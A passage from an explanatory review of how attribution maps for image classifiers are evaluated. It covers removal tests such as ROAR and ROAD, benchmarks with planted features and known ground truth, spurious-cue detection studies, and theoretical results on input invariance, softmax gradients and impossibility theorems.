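Retraining also allows the new network to learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* noted in 2019. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the top-scored pixels leaves a gap where the object was. The new network can learn to classify the picture from the gap's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

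They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Call the set of removed positions the mask. The information about the class in the altered image is

(information in the remaining pixels, given the mask) + (information in the mask) - (information that the mask would add to the altered image)

In the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally likely. The first term is 0 because the background contains no information about the class, and the second is 1 because the mask shows which side it is. If the gap is plainly visible, knowing the mask adds no information beyond the altered image, so the third term is 0. The total is then 0 + 1 - 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hides the gap completely, knowing the mask would add the whole bit, and the total is 0 + 1 -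 1 = 0.

Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, to find out how much masks made from attribution maps reveal about the class. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. This leakage may explain part of Hooker and colleagues' result. It makes attribution maps look worse but doesn't affect the random ranking they have to beat, because a random mask contains no information about the class.

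Their remedy is to fill the gaps less conspicuously. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognize.

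They ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first, with and without retraining. If these tests measure the same thing, the rankings should agree. The rank correlations were:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
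| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so they dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

Filling the removed pixels from their neighbours changed the ranking of the methods. When the pixels were filled with the average colour and the model was retrained, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four variants if the highest-scored pixels were removed first. With neighbour filling it was the best, ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done very well in ROAR.

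ROAD was less consistent on Food 101, a dataset of larger photographs. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely. But without retraining, which is how ROAD works, the new filling slightly reduced the agreement between the rankings from removing the highest-scored pixels first and from removing the lowest-scored first. Rong and colleagues note that many methods had very similar results on this dataset. They also suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones.

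### An advantage for blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a map usually improves its score in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. They compared blurred and original maps in 81 settings, combining three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. The blurred maps scored better in 76 settings with ROAR and 78 with ROAD, although some differences were small.

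The likely reason is that blurry maps remove solid regions, while speckled ones leave many pixels from which a network can guess what is missing. Song and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with two pixel rankings that ignore the classifier. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed a random 50% of the pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle covering 50% of the photograph.

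Blurring could also improve a map legitimately, by averaging out noise and putting the pixels in a better order. The 81 comparisons can't distinguish this from a mere bias toward solid gaps, but the random rectangle can, because it contains no information about the classifier that blurring could bring out. A smooth map such as Grad-CAM's should therefore have to beat random regions of similar size and shape, because scattered random pixels are much easier to beat.

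### Checking the scores themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how reliable removal scores are when the classifier is not retrained. They used one CIFAR-10 classifier, 10,000 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, replacing them with the average colour or random colours.

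The ranking of the methods depended on which colours replaced the removed pixels. When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the average colour, and a version of SHAP did best with random colours. The order of removal had an even larger effect. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first, a test in which a smaller fall in the output is better, roughly reversed the ranking. Gradient times input came last, and the edge detector was among the best, although its maps don't depend on the classifier.

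Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and removing those areas does little harm. Methods with signed scores give their lowest scores to the strongest evidence against the class, so removing the lowest-scored pixels first takes out pixels that may matter a great deal.

The rankings also varied from image to image. To measure this, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology for agreement between raters:

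alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Here alpha measures how well the rankings of the methods agree from image to image, with each image treated as a rater. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had ranked low fairly consistently. An average over thousands of images may therefore identify the better method overall, but it is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

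They stress that results from one model show only that removal scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Still, the finding fits the wider literature. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### How the choices affect a medical example

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined these choices with a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They measured deletion scores on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with black, white or the scan's lowest brightness. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch, so no replacement is necessary. Lower scores are better:

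| Map | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that also uses the gradient of the chosen class. No method was clearly better than random with black patches, and HiResCAM was slightly worse, but all three were much better with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues think that the black patches, which were darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered which patches of the image the tester removed. They recommend attention masking for transformers.

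Which of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did better also changed, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column, so this is weak evidence that the replacement affects which is better. Their advantage over random maps changed much more clearly.

The choice of class also had a large effect. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion score (lower is better) from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from using maps specific to one class.

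They say the result can also depend on patch size and on whether the tester records the probability of the predicted class or the correct one, but they varied neither. The experiment with random rectangles suggests that patch size could matter a lot. The classifier was also right for only 57% of the test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate one.

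### Faults that only one kind of test can find

Removal tests can detect maps that depend on the weights but highlight the wrong pixels. For example, the program that turns weights into random noise should do no better than a random ordering of the pixels. A removal test would also reveal Grad-CAM's error in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, because covering the dead strip would leave the logits unchanged.

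Randomization tests can catch the opposite fault, in which a map highlights useful pixels without depending on what the classifier has learned. A program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier could do well on deletion tests, but its map would not change after randomization. This may be one reason Binder and colleagues found opposite rankings.

Some researchers now check attribution maps with both deletion and insertion scores and a model randomization test. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) did this in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, where they made Grad-CAM maps for a small network that recognizes hand signs, to check that it was using the hand and not the background.

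## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Some researchers build the images, or the network, so that they know in advance which pixels the classifier must use or cannot use. They then measure how much of the map falls on the right pixels. Yona and Greenfeld did this on a small scale with their paired photographs, in which only one of the two pictures determined the label. Removal tests, by contrast, infer what a classifier relies on from its reaction to damaged images.

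These experiments fail if the classifier doesn't use the feature that the experimenter planted. A network trained on photographs with a watermark may ignore the watermark and recognize the bird, in which case a map that highlights the bird is correct. Each study therefore needs a separate check of what the network uses, and some of these checks are much stronger than others.

### Objects pasted on scenes

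Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random places on photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared in every kind of scene, which gave 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog should matter much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier. To check this, they took away the object or the scene and measured accuracy again:

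| Image | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene alone | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. They then scored each attribution method in three ways:

- Model contrast is the average score of the object's pixels in the object classifier's map, minus their average score in the scene classifier's map.
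- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene classifier's map gives the pasted object a lower score than the piece of scene it covers. A random region gets about 50%.
- Input independence uses a picture of a dog that Yang and Kim adjusted until adding it to a photograph hardly changed the logits. It is the share of images in which the dog changes the region's average score by less than 10%.

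Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast of the attribution maps. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures, but the gradient had low model contrast, so the ranking depends on the measure. Most of the other methods gave a much higher score to the dog, which had no effect on the classifier, in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim think this is partly because some methods multiply by the input, and the dog is plainly visible in the photograph.

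They also trained ten scene classifiers that differed in how many kinds of scene contained dogs. A dog is a useful clue if dogs appear only in bamboo forests, but it becomes less useful as they appear in more kinds of scene, and useless once they appear in all of them. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on forests from 97% to 78% when dogs appeared only there, and from 95% to 93% when they appeared everywhere. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked this decline in its importance, but guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges every time.

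### A feature that must carry the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that Yang and Kim had tested their classifiers on images unlike those in training. Accuracy might have fallen on grey backgrounds only because the network hadn't been trained on them. This objection is fair for the two figures near 10%, but it hardly affects the 95.5%, because a classifier that does slightly better without the objects can't have depended on them much.

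Their own design makes the planted feature the only route to high accuracy:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse, and assign each photograph a positive or negative label at random.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label.
3. Train a network on the result and keep it only if its accuracy is high.

The species no longer predicts the label, so an accurate network must be using the artifact. A network that ignored the artifact would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images. The network can also recognize the negative class by the watermark's absence, so Zhou and colleagues define the correct region as the whole area where a watermark could appear.

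They trained 100 networks with five kinds of artifact (blurring, dimming, a shift in colour, noise and a watermark), and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, they calculated the share of each map's total absolute score that fell inside the correct area, which they expected to be nearly 100%. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best with an average of 69%, but a random map would have scored about 40%, because the correct area covered 40% of the image on average. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

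A share below 100% is not always an error in the map. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. If a bird's wing moves the winning logit from 8 to 7, the answer stays the same, but a faithful map should still give the wing some score. This might explain a share of 90%, but it is a less convincing explanation for shares close to those of a random map.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the probability r that a photograph kept its original label. A network that sees only the bird can be right at most a fraction r of the time. For a perfectly accurate network, Shapley values then assign the artifact at least 1.5 - r of the total credit for accuracy, which is all of it at r = 0.5 and at least 80% at r = 0.7. SHAP's scores for watermarks followed this pattern, but its scores for the other artifacts did not. The comparison is loose because SHAP divides up the output for one image rather than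 the accuracy over many.

### One informative block and one empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the plain gradient on images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained a square pattern that was the same in every image and so carried no information. Which block was on top varied at random from image to image.

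The networks that Shah and colleagues trained reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting every pixel of the empty block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, which is good evidence that the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks, a ResNet18 and a fully connected network, highlighted both blocks. The researchers also trained robust networks, which learn from images altered slightly in the way that most harms the prediction. These networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

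Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit can appear in the dataset's images, including places where the image being explained has none. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image. The maps of ordinary networks then highlighted only the top block.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. Each input has d blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. The other blocks contain only weak noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that training has a possible end point at which the gradient is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on inputs of ten blocks, each a single number, the gradient was spread evenly over the five blocks where the signal could appear.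 In a robust network of the same kind, the gradient was concentrated on the block with the signal.

The result again shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. If f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ and the signal is in the third place, the input is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), because a signal in any of the five places would raise the output. The contributions are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient correctly shows which places could change the output, but it doesn't show which one contains the evidence.

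### Grids of photographs and artificial birds

Grid benchmarks place photographs of different classes side by side and test the attribution map for one class. The score is the share of positive attribution in that class's cell, so a map with no information gets 0.25 on a 2-by-2 grid and 0.11 on a 3-by-3 grid. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and its extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), use three versions of the test.

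In GridPG, an ordinary network sees the whole grid, so a wolf in the next cell may also raise the logit for "husky". DiFull cuts the network's connections so that the other cells cannot affect the logit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used the same idea when they built a dead strip into VGG-16. DiPart cuts only some of the connections. On CIFAR-10 the attribution methods performed much as they had on ImageNet, and they generally did worse on the larger grids.

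Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, point out that a grid may also be unlike any image the network was trained on. They avoided this with 50,500 computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the program can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce a kind of image that was absent from training. For these incomplete birds, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct.

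A part's importance is how much the logit falls when the program leaves that part out of the image. Suppose the logit falls by 6 without the beak, by 3 without the wings and by 1 without the tail. The map's scores should then be highest inside the beak, lower inside the wings and lowest inside the tail. The right answer comes from measuring the network's output, so the test does not assume that the network uses a particular part.

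Like occlusion, removing one part at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this measure treats the parts as if the network handled each one separately. Another of their measures accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

### Faults in the data, the model and the test image

An engineer is more likely to want a map that reveals a fault in the model than one that locates a beak. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tests which of several kinds of deliberately planted fault the maps reveal. This report covered its test of reset weights earlier, with the randomization tests.

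The researchers planted a fault in the training data by putting every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared each method's maps with a mask that marked only the background as important. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for most of the 15 methods, but only 0.06 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 0.08 for VarGrad, which had both done well in ROAR. With a second mask, weighted by the map of the background alone, every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad scored 0.98. This mask is a weaker standard because it comes partly from the maps under test.

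The researchers concluded that the maps reveal the background fault. Zhou and colleagues dispute that the background is the only right answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate with the animals alone, so a map that highlights the dog might also be correct.

The maps did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the map of a mislabelled image with its map from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so an engineer would be unlikely to spot the wrong label.

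The last fault was a test image of the wrong kind. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its gradient maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.70, while their rank correlation was 0.001. The two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, but a viewer would see a shirt in both maps.

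In a study with 54 participants, each person acted as a quality tester for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
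| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels and those with reset weights mainly because the predictions were wrong. The background fault was the only one they needed the map to detect. Most noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network, and with integrated gradients the median recommendation was no lower than for the normal network. The researchers caution that people might rely on maps more in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

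### A cue that nobody suspects

In all these experiments the experimenter knows where to look, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the engineer's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They planted a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class.

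To check whether a network relies on a cue, they add the cue to images that the network doesn't assign to the associated class and count how often its answer switches to that class. They call a network spurious if this happens more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happens less than 10% of the time for every cue.

On images with a tag, the maps of spurious networks did highlight it. The trouble is that the maps of normal networks often highlighted it as well. These figures are the SSIM between each map and a mask that contains only the tag:

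| Method | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer needs to know how much the scores differ between spurious and normal networks, and for the dogs this difference is small for every method. That includes guided backpropagation, which has the best scores for the spurious networks alone. With the plain gradient, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the maps of the network that relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

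Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without a tag, since an engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at such images. For hands, the SSIM was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem, although by their rule of thumb a value below 0.4 means only weak similarity. The lower figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

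They then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, after telling some of them about possible spurious cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of a spurious network was 3 whether or not people knew about the cues. With predictions alone, it was 4. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among people who knew about the cues and used TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names in advance.

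Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They planted a square, a stripe or noise in simple pictures of shapes and trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each cue. They trained another classifier to tell from a single integrated gradients map which kind of network it came from, and tested this classifier on maps from 60 unseen networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% on three-dimensional ones, even for images that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class.

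Cardozo and colleagues also found that the comparison on clean images hardly separates good maps from useless ones. In a simulation, ideal maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996.

Their result shows that a spurious cue can leave traces throughout a network's maps. Engineers can't yet use it to find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether each relied on that cue.

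### Shortcuts that maps did expose

Maps have nevertheless led researchers to shortcuts that nobody planted. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

One study compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarize an image's local patterns. Both recognized horses well. For some photographs, LRP maps of the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the older classifier highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed line of text in that corner naming their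 source.

The map only suggested this explanation, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the images. Cutting out the text greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they added the text to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also used a shortcut, which people missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with SpRAy, a procedure that groups similar maps within a class. One group of "aeroplane" maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network needed square images, so a program had padded the edges, and the padding for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

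These successes are compatible with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022. The source text was small and visible, and it appeared in many of the photographs that people inspected. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps can reveal a visible cue in an image that contains it. Maps of clean images, or of a blurred background, are a harder test. The padding shortcut suggests that comparing many maps may reveal what people miss in single ones. But such cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because researchers seldom publish heatmap inspections that found nothing.

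### From planted features to natural ones

Success with one planted feature doesn't reliably predict success even with another. SHAP's scores followed watermarks but not changes in colour, and the methods that found a hospital tag did poorly on a blurred background. Planted features also tend to be simpler than natural ones. A watermark is in one place and is either there or not, while a classifier may recognize a husky from its ears, fur and surroundings together, and rely on some of these when others are hidden.

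Yang and Kim argue that failures are more informative than successes, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, while passing does not guarantee that it will work on real photographs. This seems right when the cause of the failure is also present in real photographs. Feature leakage is an example, because objects in photographs change position just as the digits did.

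Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in ordinary image collections. They trained some new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and others on only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, with fewer than 40% of the pixels kept, accuracy was higher with the pixels that had the smallest gradients in ordinary ResNets. When the gradients came from robust networks, accuracy was higher with the largest-gradient pixels. These results agree with the block experiment, but the test shares the weaknesses of ROAR because it retrains networks. The failure is also not universal, since the gradients of ordinary fully connected networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers.

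Making the pictures more realistic may matter less than one would expect. When Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured the parts of their birds, the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. However, the birds still had five separate parts, and natural objects don't divide into parts so clearly.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining a real model, its developers should plant a known feature in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and check that the chosen method highlights it. A hospital, for example, could add a faint mark to its own X-rays. This would test the method on the kind of image and network it will be used on, but only for the kinds of fault that the developers thought of planting.

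## What mathematical results show about contribution scores

A randomization test changes the model and checks whether the map changes too. The converse test uses two models that give the same answer for every image and checks whether their maps match, as one might expect them to.

### The same model with a different number for black

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair from a network that classifies handwritten digits. The first network takes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became -1 and white became 0, and corrected the first layer to compensate. If a first-layer unit has weights w and the shift is m, the correction is

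new bias = old bias - w · m

The unit's total is then w · (x + m) + old bias - w · m = w · x + old bias, as before, so all later activations, logits and gradients stay the same.

The function f = 2a - b + 0.5c from the first section shows what happens to gradient times input. Subtracting 1 from each feature turns the input (3, 4, 0) into (2, 3, -1), and a new bias of 1.5 keeps the output at 2:

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Score | Shifted value | Score |
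|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| b | -1 | 4 | -4 | 3 | -3 |
| c | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -0.5 |

For the digits, the maps changed for gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, but not for the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that if a change to the input doesn't affect the model's output, it shouldn't affect the map either.

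One reply is that the second set of scores is correct for a different baseline. The scores 4, -3 and -0.5 are also the scores for f in the first section with a baseline of (1, 1, 1). Lowering every input by 1 while keeping the baseline at zero has the same effect as raising the baseline by 1. In the digit experiment, zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so the maps should differ because one compares the digit with a black picture and the other with a white one. If the baseline shifts along with the images, integrated gradients gives identical scores for both networks.

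Kindermans and colleagues partly confirm this, since integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data. They then made this baseline fail by adding a checkered pattern to every image, and designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would remove it from the integrated gradients map. This correction isn't possible for gradient times input, which has no adjustable baseline.

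The experiment is still a useful warning, because software often rescales pixel values before classifying an image. If rescaling makes zero stand for the average colour, someone who leaves the baseline at zero is using that colour as the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

### The same probabilities with different gradients

The plain gradient passed this test because both networks had the same logits. But two networks can have different logits and still agree on every probability. Most classifiers compute probabilities with the softmax function:

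probability of class i = exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + ... + exp(Sₙ)]

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged for every image, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. However, it changes each logit's gradient with respect to the image by the gradient of g, which can be almost anything.

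Suppose the logit for "husky" is 2 × face and the logit for "wolf" is 2 × snow, where each feature measures how strongly that thing appears in the photograph. The second network adds 5 × sky to both logits. For a photograph with face = 1, snow = 0.5 and sky = 1:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "husky" and "wolf" | 2 and 1 | 7 and 6 |
| Probability of "husky" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
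| Gradient of the "husky" logit (face, snow, sky) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) |

The second network's map highlights the sky most, although the sky can't affect the network's prediction. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives the sky a score of 5.

This misleading map would pass the model randomization test. The 5 is one of the network's weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers would change the sky's score. The map depends on the model, but mostly on a part that doesn't affect the decision.

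The problem comes from explaining one logit on its own. The difference between the "husky" and "wolf" logits has the gradient (2, -2, 0) in both networks because the added term cancels. Removal tests that record a single logit have the same problem, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

Adding g doesn't change the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, so another option is to use the gradient of the loss. However, Srinivas and Fleuret show that this gradient can be unreliable too. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss never changes it by more than 0.001, but can change its gradient by as much as 10.

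None of this shows that ordinary training adds a large irrelevant term to the logits. Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others.

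They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to improve this implicit model and one to worsen it. To judge the maps, they removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. The networks with improved implicit models had better maps than the network with the worsened model, even though that network was more accurate (74.9%) than one of the others (72.2%).

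The improved networks' gradients even explained an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This fits the hypothesis, but any map that locates the object may score well on the test. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

### Contribution scores and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contribution scores can be no better than guessing for predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output, although people often read a positive score as a sign that it would. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

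With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score as the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Here are three models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Score at 2 | Effect of raising the input from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Output rises |
| Plateau | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
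| Peak | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

All three have a score of 1, so the score doesn't determine what a small increase would do. Models that behave identically near the input can also have different scores. The function 3 - x matches the peak model between 1 and 3, but its score is 1 - 3 = -2.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any contribution score and any behaviour near the input, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both. The class must include functions that behave in the chosen way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of input changes being considered.

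Suppose a person uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let p be the probability that the person's rule is correct on the rising model where it does worst, and let q be the same for falling models. Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, so p + q = 1. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the score can make p + q greater than 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds at all to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

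This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over a simple family of models, axⁿ - x, with a drawn from a bell curve. They report that the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between a quarter and a half of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. For n = 2 and a baseline split equally between -0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.36a - 1 and the slope is 2a - 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

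Their condition on the baseline is not quite sufficient, though. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets it, but the score is then 0.36a - 0.2, which has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. This baseline is much closer to the input, so the change between the two is a better guide to what happens near the input.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For small enough changes, it reliably distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that doesn't. In the table, its values at 2 are 0.5, 0 and -1. It can fail for larger changes. The peak model's gradient at 2 is negative, so lowering the input slightly raises the output, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

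Bilodeau and colleagues tested these predictions on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images. The image result is weak evidence about how people use heatmaps, because people look at regions rather than single pixels, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

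### Limits of the theorem, and a more direct test

In all three models, the score of 1 correctly gives the change in output from the baseline to the input, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP or integrated gradients miscalculates contributions. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is a different claim.

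Linear models are an exception, because their output changes at the same rate everywhere. Trained networks might also be more regular than the theorem assumes. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say that anyone who relies on it needs to state and justify the extra assumption.

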